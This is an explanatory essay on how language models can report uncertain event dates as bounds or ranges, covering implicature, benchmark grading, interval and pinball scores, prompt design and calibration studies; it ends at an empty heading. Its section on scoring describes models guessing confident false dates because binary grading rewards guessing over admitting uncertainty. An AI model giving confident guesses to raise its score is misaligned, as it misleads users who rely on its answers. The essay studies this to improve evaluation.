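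- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners use these expectations to infer things the speaker has not literally said, and Grice calls such an inference an implicature. "She had left by 20 March" is literally true even if she left in 2024. But a listener will assume that a speaker who knew she had left by 6 March would have said "by 6 March", because it is more informative, and will conclude that she probably left not long before the 20th.

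This inference is harmless if the reporting lag is short, but misleading if the date comes from an annual report, which might mention a departure from ten months earlier. Replacing "by" with "no later than" is unlikely to help, because Grice argues that an implicature of this kind usually survives rewording that keeps the same content. An extra clause can cancel it, as in "She had left by 20 March, but the report doesn't say how long before."

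Grice also explains why a bound is a cooperative answer. In one of his examples, a traveller planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives, and a speaker replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs more detail, but the speaker lacks the evidence to give it. The traveller can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that maxims often conflict in this way. A reader who sees "on or before 20 March" can likewise infer that the exact day is unknown.

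### Hedged dates and confident ranges

Models often express uncertainty by hedging a single date. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked online workers to rate how confident a sentence sounded from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it was true. Five people rated "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" at 45 to 65, averaging 55. A sentence that began "I'm positive" and named a year scored 85 to 95. One that gave no date and declined to confirm the day, month and year of a performance still scored 25 to 45.

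Tao and colleagues' instructions included examples with suggested scores, such as 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "It might have been", each followed by a date, so the ratings partly reflect the researchers' own views. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the average for the intended level of confidence. Ordinary readers probably disagree more than the finished dataset suggests. The researchers consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

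Models can also misread hedges in another model's answer. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that seven of ten models translated words such as "probably" into probabilities much as people do. However, the models' readings depended on whether the statement was true, which suggests that their own knowledge influenced them. A model that passes a date to another program should therefore state the earliest and latest possible dates.

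A hedge on a single date doesn't show which other dates are possible. Someone could say "It might have been 20 March" when unsure between two days or between two decades. "She left between 3 and 20 March" gives the possible days, and a model can state it with full confidence if the sources are sound. Adding "I think" to that range would suggest that the sources are doubtful. If only the staff page is doubtful, the model should hedge only the limit that page supports: "She had left by 20 March, and probably not before 3 March."

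Some software treats a range of dates as doubt about each date in it. In one prompt that Tao and colleagues tested, a model has to split an answer into separate claims and rate how decisive each one is. In the prompt's example, an answer that places an event in a television series in "either the first or second episode" should become two claims with a score of 0.5 each. By the same method, "between 3 and 20 March" would become 18 claims with a score of about 0.06 each, and the output would no longer show that the range as a whole was certain.

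Naming a day may also make an answer sound more reliable than its hedge suggests. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, report that people see an estimate as more precise and trust it more when it uses finer units. They studied quantities, but "probably on 20 March" may similarly sound more reliable than "probably in March".

### Objections to ranges

There is good evidence that people dislike wide ranges. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates in order of preference. In one case, they compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and were told the correct number was 159. Although only the wide range contained it, 90% preferred the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people weigh accuracy against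 informativeness and will accept some error to get a more useful answer.

To measure accuracy, they divide the distance between the truth and the best guess by the width of the range:

error relative to width = |t − m| / g,

where t is the truth, m is the best guess or the middle of the range, and g is the width. For "140–150", this is 14 / 10 = 1.4, and for "50–300" it is 16 / 250 = 0.06. By this measure the wide range is far more accurate. But the middle of the narrow range, 145, is slightly closer to the truth than the middle of the wide one, 175. Anyone who treated each range as a rough guess had reason to prefer the narrow one.

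The participants also knew how small the error was, whereas someone who asks when the laboratory head left can't tell how far off the answer is. An error of a few days can matter, for example under the rule about reporting long vacancies to the funder.

The preference for narrow answers also affects the people who give them. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that would contain the truth 95% of the time, but the ranges did so only 43% of the time. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can appreciate a precise answer at once but discovers mistakes later, if at all.

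They did find that wider ranges went with larger errors, and they suggest reading such ranges as a sign of how large the error might be rather than as firm limits. A reader used to ranges of that kind may take "3 to 20 March" to mean "about 11 March, give or take a week or so". If the limits come from dated sources, the answer should say so: "She was still listed on 3 March, and an article of 20 March reports that she had left."

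A model can give a best estimate along with the bound. "She left on or before 20 March, probably between 17 and 20 March" is as informative as the narrow estimate alone, and it is still true if she left on 6 March. Participants in the United Nations study had to choose between a narrow and a wide range, so the study does not show how people would rate an answer that gives both.

#### Evasiveness and length

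Ranges can be evasive. A spokesperson who knows that the laboratory head left on 6 March but says "earlier this spring" is withholding information. Grice distinguishes a speaker who refuses to say more from one who lacks the evidence to say more. A model can make clear which applies by explaining what is missing, for example "the article doesn't give the day". A range much wider than the evidence requires, such as "some time in the 2020s", is also evasive.

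Stating the uncertainty adds little length. "She left on 20 March" has five words, and "She left on or before 20 March" has seven. "She left between 3 and 20 March, probably in the last few days" has 13. Explaining the sources takes more space, but a model can leave the explanation out of a short answer and give it on request.

#### People who need one date

If someone needs a single date, for instance to fill in a form, the best choice depends on what they will use it for. Under the lag assumption, 20 March is the most likely day. Someone checking whether the former head used her computer account after leaving should start from 3 March, because starting later could miss some activity. Someone who wants to be sure that she had already gone should use 20 March. If the use is unclear, the model can give the most likely day and label it as an estimate: "If you need one date, 20 March is the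 most likely, but it is an estimate."

If the model has no reason to favour any day, it can use the middle of the range. That date needs an even clearer label, since 11 March is not in any of the sources and a reader might otherwise assume it is.

### When a single date is right

A model should give a single date when a reliable source states it. If the laboratory publishes a notice on 23 March that its head "left on 18 March", the model should answer "on 18 March" instead of giving a range. The notice must refer to her actual last day, not her resignation or a plan to leave.

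An ordinary news article can be enough to name a day. "She left on Wednesday", in an article written on Friday 20 March, means 18 March. For some events, an official document sets the date, as when a law specifies the day it takes effect. A single date is also correct when the earliest and latest possible dates are the same, for example if she chaired a meeting on the morning of 20 March and the laboratory announced that evening that she had left.

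Hedging a well-documented date can mislead readers too. Grice observes that when a speaker volunteers that something is certain and lists the evidence, a listener may wonder whether it is disputed. "According to the laboratory, she left on 18 March" identifies the source without raising that doubt.

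## Scoring answers that give a range

Many tests of language models award one point for an answer that matches a reference and zero for any other answer. Suppose a question asks when the laboratory head left, and the reference answer is 18 March. "On or before 20 March" is true but scores zero. Guessing a single day scores higher on average. A model that picks one of the 18 possible days at random averages 0.056 points, and a model that names 20 March averages 0.5 if each extra day of reporting lag is half as likely as the one before.

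Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday in day-month format, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the paper, explains that a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

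The same holds for any guess with some chance of being right, so to get the highest score, a model should never decline to answer, or answer "sometime in autumn" when it could name 30 September. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

### Date questions in SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", so that each question had a single indisputable answer. This makes grading easy, but it leaves out events for which sources give only an earliest or latest possible date. A language model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect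 or not attempted.

The grading instructions have no rule for date bounds. The closest rule, for numbers, says that if a paper has 120,000 citations, the answer "more than 50k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. By the same reasoning, "on or before 20 March" would get the same mark as "I don't know". A coarse date may score worse. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions as a check, Wei and colleagues judged 41 answers wrong, seven of them because they were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.

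Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. They corrected reference dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. For the time an Indian chief justice served, the range is one year plus 160 to 162 days. Dates got no such range, so if a question asked which day he took office, only that day would be correct.

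The new instructions also change how the grader treats a list of possible answers. The original grader marked such a list incorrect. The new one marks it not attempted, unless the answer settles on one candidate, in which case the grader judges only that candidate. For example, a model might answer, "She left on or before 20 March, most likely on the 20th." If she left on 18 March, the bound is true and the estimate was reasonable, but the grader would probably mark the answer incorrect because it settles on the wrong day. Without the estimate, the answer would count as not attempted, so the model does better by leaving out information that a reader could use.

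The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a later paper that also uses SimpleQA, don't make clear how to grade bounds. They count an answer as not attempted if it is "too vague to make a factual claim", but as incorrect if it is "incomplete". "On or before 20 March" makes a factual claim and is incomplete, so a grader could reasonably choose either mark.

These rules suit SimpleQA, which tests whether a model remembers established facts. A bound is a poor answer when the exact date is on record. But a high score on such a test does not show that a model can handle evidence that leaves the date open.

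### Penalties for wrong answers

Subtracting points for errors can discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%.

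If all 18 days are equally likely, naming a day loses points on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/17 of a point. If the lag makes 20 March 50% likely, the penalty has to exceed 1 point.

SimpleQA's own combined score discourages guessing less than it may seem to. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the true threshold is lower. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, with probability p, adds 2 to its numerator, so the attempt raises the score on average if p > F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

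The choice of score can reverse a ranking. The first three figures for each model come from OpenAI, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 30% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

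Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated penalties for wrong answers on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With their safeguard, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than declining every question.

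Penalties make "I don't know" score higher than a bad guess, but they don't give a true bound any more credit than "I don't know". If a model answers "18 March" and then "20 March", the safeguard makes it decline, and the reader never learns that both answers fell in the same week. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer.

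### One date with a confidence score

A test can also ask for a date and a level of confidence. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, built a test from 2,256 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In 139 of them the model has to predict when something will happen, such as the announcement of GPT-5. It must give one calendar date and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the date is d days from the truth, the error is

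2 / (1 + e^(−α|d|)) − 1,

where α sets how quickly the error grows. The result is 0 for the exact day and approaches 1 for distant ones, so a near miss earns partial credit.

To score the confidence, the test turns each answer into a normal distribution centred on the date, with a wider distribution for lower confidence. A model can therefore express uncertainty only equally in both directions. If it answered "20 March" for the laboratory head in this format, half of its probability would fall after the article that reported her gone. It could reduce that share only by naming an earlier date, which no source gives.

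The published results are weak evidence of how well models estimate dates. Most of the models scored 1.00, the worst possible score, or very close to it, and each was tested on only 4 to 26 of the date questions. The models were also small and are now old.

### Coverage and the interval score

If a model may answer with a range, the simplest measure is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true date. A model that gives 90% ranges should have about 90% coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasts, note that a model can reach perfect coverage by always giving a range from minus infinity to plus infinity. It could also score exactly 90% by giving that range nine times out of ten and an obviously wrong date the tenth time.

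They therefore also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from l to u, a true value y and a target coverage of 1 − α, the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20, so the score is the width in days, plus 20 points for each day between the true date and the nearest end of the range if the true date falls outside it. The width of "3 to 20 March" is 20 − 3 = 17, although the range includes 18 days. A single date has a width of zero.

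The range "3 to 20 March" always scores 17, its width in days, because the true date is inside it. "20 March" has no width, but with 18 equally likely days it misses by 8.5 days on average, so its average score is 20 × 8.5 = 170. The last column of the table assumes the halving reporting lag.

| Answer | Average score, all 18 days equally likely | Average score, halving lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 20 March | 78 | 78 |
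| 3 to 20 March | 17 | 17 |
| 17 to 20 March | 120 | 5.5 |
| 11 March | 90 | 160 |
| 20 March | 170 | 20 |

If nothing is known about the lag, the full range is by far the best answer in the table. When the lag is taken into account, "17 to 20 March" does best. Its width adds 3 points to its penalty, and misses add another 2.5 on average, because the truth falls outside the range by an average of one eighth of a day. The single date does worse than the full range even with the favourable lag.

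The score can also be used to decide how far to extend a range. Adding a day at one end raises the score by 1 point but lowers it, on average, by 20 times the chance that the event lies beyond that end, so the day is worth adding if that chance is above 5%. With the lag, there is a 6.25% chance that she left before 17 March. Extending the range to "16 to 20 March" therefore lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.25, the lowest possible.

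Qin and Andriushchenko call the score "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting what they believe. A forecaster loses points for giving a wide range, or for giving one so narrow that it misses the answer. No model in the study reached 90% coverage.

A 90% range is narrower than a range that the evidence guarantees. If 100 days were equally likely, a range that left out about five days at each end would score best. A model that reported all 100 days would score a few points worse, even though its range was certain to contain the true date. A test of guaranteed ranges should use a stricter level such as 99.9%, where a model loses 2,000 points for each day that the true date falls outside its range.

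The other difficulty is scale, because a medieval battle whose date range spans decades would outweigh hundreds of recent departures in an average. Qin and Andriushchenko solve this for quantities by taking logarithms, but the logarithm of a calendar year means little because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary. An alternative is to report separate averages for events with short and long ranges.

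### Scoring "on or before"

If the article of 20 March is the only source, the correct answer has no earliest date. Its width is infinite, and so is its interval score. A one-sided score avoids this by judging only the limit that the model gave. For a latest possible date b that should hold 95% of the time, and an event date e, the score is

0.95 × (e − b) if the event falls after the bound, and 0.05 × (b − e) if it doesn't.

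An answer loses 0.95 points for each day the event falls after the bound and 0.05 points for each day it falls before. A bound that is one day too early therefore loses as many points as one that is 19 days too late. Statisticians call this penalty the pinball loss. Schneider and Bell (2026) use it in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models* to train models that date artworks from images.

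With the 18 days equally likely, "on or before 20 March" has 8.5 days of slack on average and scores 0.43. "On or before 31 March" is also certain to be true but scores worse, at 0.98, because it is 11 days looser than necessary. "On or before 11 March" scores 2.48, because half of the possible days fall after that date.

For an earliest possible date, the two weights are swapped. The interval score for a 90% range is 20 times the sum of the scores for its two limits. In the laboratory example, each limit of the full range has an average score of 0.425, so the average interval score is 20 × (0.425 + 0.425) = 17.

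The slack depends on when the event happened, which the model may have no way to know. If the laboratory head had left two years before the article, "on or before 20 March" would score about 36.5, even though the documents supported no better bound. Subtracting the score of the best supported bound removes this effect. That bound then always scores zero, and "on or before 31 March" scores 0.55 whatever the true date. This doesn't change which answer is best, because the same amount is subtracted from every answer.

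### Several levels of precision

A test can also accept dates of different precision and give more credit for more precise ones. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call their version GRANOLA QA. In one example, they asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It answered "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". He was born on 1 December 1958, so every answer was wrong, although the model had evidently learned the year.

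GRANOLA QA lists the acceptable answers from finest to coarsest and gives two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any item on the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness depends on the position i of the finest item that matches:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)),

or 0 if nothing matches. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value gives coarse answers less credit. With λ = 0.5, the scores for Bils would be:

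| Answer | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1958 | 1 | 1.00 |
| December 1958 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1958 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 22 March 1958 | 0 | 0 |

"I don't know" scores 0 for informativeness, and the accuracy figure leaves it out.

Yona and colleagues applied the method to 12,452 questions and compared ways of getting answers from Google's PaLM 2 models. One way is to take several answers and keep only what they have in common, which would turn the three birthdays into "1958". With ordinary answering, the medium-sized model was wrong half the time, and about 5% of its answers were correct but coarse. Letting it decline cut the errors to between 35 and 37%, but it declined about 20% of the questions. Combining several answers cut the errors by a similar amount, but the model declined only 7% of the questions, and 20% of its answers were correct but coarse. The gain came largely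 from replacing wrong details with less precise but true answers.

The 16 kinds of question in that dataset cover facts such as where someone was born or who wrote a book, but not when something happened, so the results apply to dates only by analogy. Coarse answers are easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model could guess "the 20th century" for many people from their names alone, so a test should measure how often such guesses are right.

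Ranges don't fit easily into a list of nested levels such as day, month and year. "3 to 20 March" is longer than a day but shorter than a month, and a range from 20 February to 9 March fits no level finer than the year. "On or before 20 March" doesn't fit any level because it has no start date.

GRANOLA QA matches answers by shared words, which is also unreliable for bounds. If the reference is "20 March 2026", a standard measure of word overlap gives "on or before 20 March 2026" a score of 0.67 and "after 20 March 2026" 0.86. The false answer scores higher because it contains fewer extra words. A grader should therefore convert each answer into an earliest and a latest date before making any comparison.

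### When the reference is a range

When nobody knows the exact date, the reference answer may itself be a range. Museum catalogues often date works to a period such as 1620–1630. Schneider and Bell collected 6,000 artworks with dates from Wikidata, a public database. They turned "circa 1400" into 1380–1420 and "circa 2000" into 1995–2005, since dates for recent works tend to be more precise. They trained models to predict a range of years from an image.

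For coverage and the interval score, they used the midpoint of each catalogue range as the true year. They describe this as a practical approximation, but it can reward the wrong answer when the reference range is wide. If the reference were "3 to 20 March", its midpoint would fall between 11 and 12 March. The answer "10 to 13 March" contains that midpoint and would get an interval score of 3, better than the correct range's 17. Averaged over all 18 possible days, the narrow answer scores 65, far worse than 17.

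Schneider and Bell also compared their predictions with the full catalogue ranges. Overlap is the share of predictions that include at least one year of the catalogue range, and containment is the share that include all of it. The table compares their model based on CLIP, a system that relates images to text, with a baseline that ignored the image and always gave the same very wide range. Both were adjusted using past errors, with a target of 80% coverage.

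| Measure | CLIP model | Baseline that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint coverage | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Overlap | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Containment | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Average width | 235 years | 469 years |
| Interval score | 309 | 517 |

The baseline did better on the first three measures simply because its ranges were twice as wide. Widening a range can raise its overlap and containment scores, just as it can raise coverage, so a test that uses overlap or containment must also measure width.

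Another possible measure is the Jaccard score, which divides the length of the overlap by the total length the two ranges cover together. Schneider and Bell did not use it because an exact year has a length of zero, so a prediction that contained it would still score zero. Counting whole days solves this. Against a reference of 3 to 20 March, "1 to 20 March" would score 18/20 = 90%, "17 to 20 March" 4/18 = 22%, and "20 March" 1/18 = 5.6%. The method still fails for open ranges because they contain an unlimited number of days.

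A reference range taken from a catalogue reflects doubt about the true date, so nobody can tell whether a narrower answer is right. If the range is instead worked out from the documents given to a model, a narrower answer goes beyond what those documents support, even if it happens to be true.

### A test of date bounds

A test of whether models report bounds honestly needs both the true date and the range that the documents support. It could work as follows:

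1. Choose events whose exact day is on record, preferably from after the model's training data ends. Ask about each one without documents first, and drop those that the model can already date.
2. Give the model only documents that bound the date, such as the staff page of 3 March and the article of 20 March. Remove any that state the day.
3. Work out the supported range from the documents, and have a second person check it.
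4. Ask for an earliest date, a latest date and an optional best estimate in separate fields, any of which the model may leave blank.
5. Grade truth, width and unsupported precision separately.

Separate fields avoid a known weakness of automatic graders. When Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each answer ten times, the answers it marked inconsistently included hedged ones.

An answer is true if its range contains the event date. It shows unsupported precision if it rules out days the documents allow, and it is too wide if it allows days they rule out. Suppose the laboratory head left on 18 March and the model has both documents.

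| Answer | True? | Days ruled out without evidence | Unnecessary days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 3 and 20 March | yes | 0 | 0 |
| on or before 20 March | yes | 0 | every day before 3 March |
| in March 2026 | yes | 0 | 13 |
| between 17 and 20 March | yes | 14 | 0 |
| on 18 March | yes | 17 | 0 |
| on 20 March | no | 17 | 0 |

An exact-match test would give full marks to "on 18 March" and none to any other answer. But "on 18 March" is true only by luck, because, like "on 20 March", it names a day that the evidence doesn't establish. "On or before 20 March" is true and supported, but it leaves out the limit given on the staff page.

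Best estimates need a separate grade from the range. "Between 3 and 20 March, probably 17 to 20 March" doesn't rule out 3 to 16 March, because the narrower period is given only as a best estimate. The tester can check whether these estimates are calibrated over many events. If 90% of them are right in the long run, the share that are right in a sample of 200 events would typically be between about 86% and 94%.

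A developer who wants a single score can still use exact match if the reference answer is the range the documents support instead of the event date. The model can then answer correctly by reading the documents correctly, and a guessed day is never marked correct. Exact match gives no partial credit, so a range that is one day too wide gets the same zero as one that is a year too wide.

If most of the test events happened on the day their articles were published, a model that always gave the publication date would look accurate, so the test should include articles published days, weeks and months after the event. It should also include some documents that state the exact day and some that give no limit on the date.

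## Prompting for date ranges and correcting their width

The question "When did she leave?" encourages a model to name a day. Asking for the earliest and latest possible dates in separate fields lets the model give a bound instead. If the prompt also makes the model go through the sources one at a time, a reader can see where each bound came from.

### A prompt for dated documents

The prompt below turns the four-step procedure for the laboratory head into instructions. It is an example, and anyone who uses it should test it on their own documents first.

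```
Event: the laboratory head's last day in her post, not her resignation
or an announcement.
Today's date: 30 March 2026.

1. List each source with its publication date. If it has none, give the
   collection date and use it only as a latest possible date.
2. Quote the words about the event. State what was true on the day they
   were written, if they are right.
3. Turn each statement into an earliest possible date, a latest possible
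   date, both or neither.
   - "Has left" gives a latest possible date.
   - "Is head" gives an earliest possible date.
   - A plan to leave shows only that she had not left yet.
   - Count "last week" from the day the words were written.
4. Take the latest of the earliest possible dates and the earliest of the
   latest possible dates. If they contradict each other, report the
   conflict and do not swap them.
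5. Return four fields:
   Earliest date (or "unknown")
   Latest date (or "unknown")
   Best estimate, with the reason for it (or "none")
   Basis: the source of each limit

Give the same day as earliest and latest date only if a source states
the day or two sources leave no other day.
```

Collection dates appear only as a fallback, because models in the experiments by Oh and colleagues kept using them despite instructions not to.

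The two answers below are also illustrations. Both respond to the staff page of 3 March and the article of 20 March.

| Field | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | 3 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
| Latest date | 20 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
| Best estimate | 17 to 20 March, assuming that the newspaper reported her departure within a few days | 20 March |
| Basis | The staff page of 3 March lists her as head. The article of 20 March reports that she "has left". | The article of 20 March reports her departure. |

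The bad answer has every field filled in but still gives a single date, because it uses the publication date as the event date and doesn't use the staff page. Software can catch this mistake by requiring a quote that states the day whenever the earliest and latest dates are the same. It can also check that the best estimate lies inside the range and that each limit matches a source. Step 4 is simple arithmetic, so a program can do it and leave only the reading to the model.

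These checks do not detect an outdated staff page, but the basis field shows the reader that the earliest date depends on that page.

### Dates and cutoffs in published instructions

Companies that run chatbots place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first question. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the prompt in English, includes a version dated 9 November 2026. This version gives the current date and puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. Under its instructions, the model should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone today. When a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it can't check.

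This advice is sensible for questions about the present, but it could lead a model to date its knowledge too late. A model might say "As of May 2026, she was head of the laboratory" even though it learned this from text written several years earlier.

The prompt of 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean page, has similar instructions and a cutoff at the end of June. It also has a rule that the model should say it doesn't know a specific fact if it has no real basis for one, which discourages inventing a day. But neither prompt's cutoff instructions mention bounds, so a model could follow them by answering "I don't know" even when it could give a bound.

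These prompts cover only some uses of the models. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search use other, unpublished versions. Updates to the prompts also don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Developers who use the API should therefore supply today's date and any rules about date ranges.

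A system prompt can also contain a wrong cutoff. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 receives a built-in prompt with the current date and a cutoff of June 2024, even through the API. Another user got the model to recall news from as late as June 2025 without a search. If both are right, the model may decline to date events it knows about. Anyone who used the stated cutoff as the latest possible date for something the model recalled could be wrong by a year.

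OpenAI publishes general rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The February 2025 version has a rule headed "Express uncertainty". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists this rule as a guideline, which is a default that other instructions can override. Such a general rule doesn't determine how to express uncertainty, so a model could follow it by hedging a single date.

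### Ranges from memory

A range from documents is as reliable as the sources and the model's reading of them. Without documents, a model can only estimate a likely range, such as "between 2011 and 2014, with 90% confidence", and someone has to test its calibration on events with known dates. The two kinds of range look the same in an answer, so the basis field should read "from memory" when the model had no documents.

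Three recent studies tested ranges of this second kind. All of them asked about quantities, so their figures can't be applied directly to dates.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a set of questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is about 10¹³, and a model responds with a range of powers of ten. Three small commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answered 500 test questions. On average, only 65% of their 99% confidence ranges contained the answer.

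Asking for more confidence made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at a 90% target, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each attempt a model takes into account only a slice of the possibilities it would otherwise consider. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, a range meant to cover 1 − α of the possibilities covers only

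β × (1 − α).

With β = 0.65, a 90% range would cover 59% and a 99% range 64%, which is close to the flat pattern the study found. The explanation fits the results, but the study did not observe such slices inside a model.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models to forecast ranges for 1,000 figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. The target was for 90% of the ranges to contain the true figure. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%.

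In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey and labour-market data, so the models were unlikely to have seen the exact figures. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%.

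| Study | Questions | Target | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | rough estimates | 99% | 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | forecasts, with a search tool | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | population statistics | 95% | 9 to 44% |

The rows differ partly because some questions were harder than others, so the table doesn't rank the models. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer versions usually did better than older ones in the same model family. None of the studies includes the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may come closer to their targets.

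#### Does more reasoning help?

Studies differ on whether more reasoning effort improves coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth. Hobor and colleagues set most of their models to low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort produced wider ranges, but across all the models it didn't significantly change coverage. In the tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, and by two to three points for two other models. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

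One possible reason is that Qin and Andriushchenko supplied background information in this test, which gave the models something to reason about. Hobor and colleagues asked for statistics from memory, and longer reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned. In either case, the gains were too small to close the gap.

A simpler change to the prompt helped about as much. When Qin and Andriushchenko stated the 90% target instead of just asking for a range, coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that asks a model to recall a date should therefore state the desired confidence level.

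### Other ways to get a range from a model

Asking a model directly for a range takes only one answer, but the studies above show that the range is often too narrow. Three other methods infer the range from how the model answers.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a range | one answer | ranges are often too narrow |
| Sampling | many answers to the same question | a repeated mistake looks like certainty |
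| Token probabilities | the model's probabilities for each possible answer | works best for a single number |
| Internal states | access to the model's internal activity | needs separate training for each model |

#### Sampling many answers

A developer can ask for a single date 100 times, sort the answers, and drop the earliest five and the latest five. The rest span the middle 90% of the model's answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Epstein and colleagues describe a way to choose a temperature at which these ranges contain the true date often enough on past questions, but they did not test it because of the cost of generating so many answers.

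They also propose asking the model for a 90% range many times. The final range runs from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits. They prove that this range approaches the correct one as the number of attempts grows, provided the model considers a different random slice on each attempt. They report no test of this method either.

#### Token probabilities

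A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the whole answer is one number, these probabilities show how much weight the model gives each alternative. Suppose a model is asked on which day in March something happened, and it gives 60% to the 20th, 20% to the 19th and 12% to the 18th. These add up to 92%, so a 90% range would be 18 to 20 March.

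For GPT-4o-mini, this method raised coverage in FermiEval from 63% to 85% at the 90% target and from 64% to 90% at the 99% target. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% targets but got worse at 90%, presumably because the ranges had become too wide. The other two companies in the study didn't provide enough probabilities to try it. A full date is also harder to handle than a single number because it takes several tokens, and the first may be only the day or the month.

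#### Internal states

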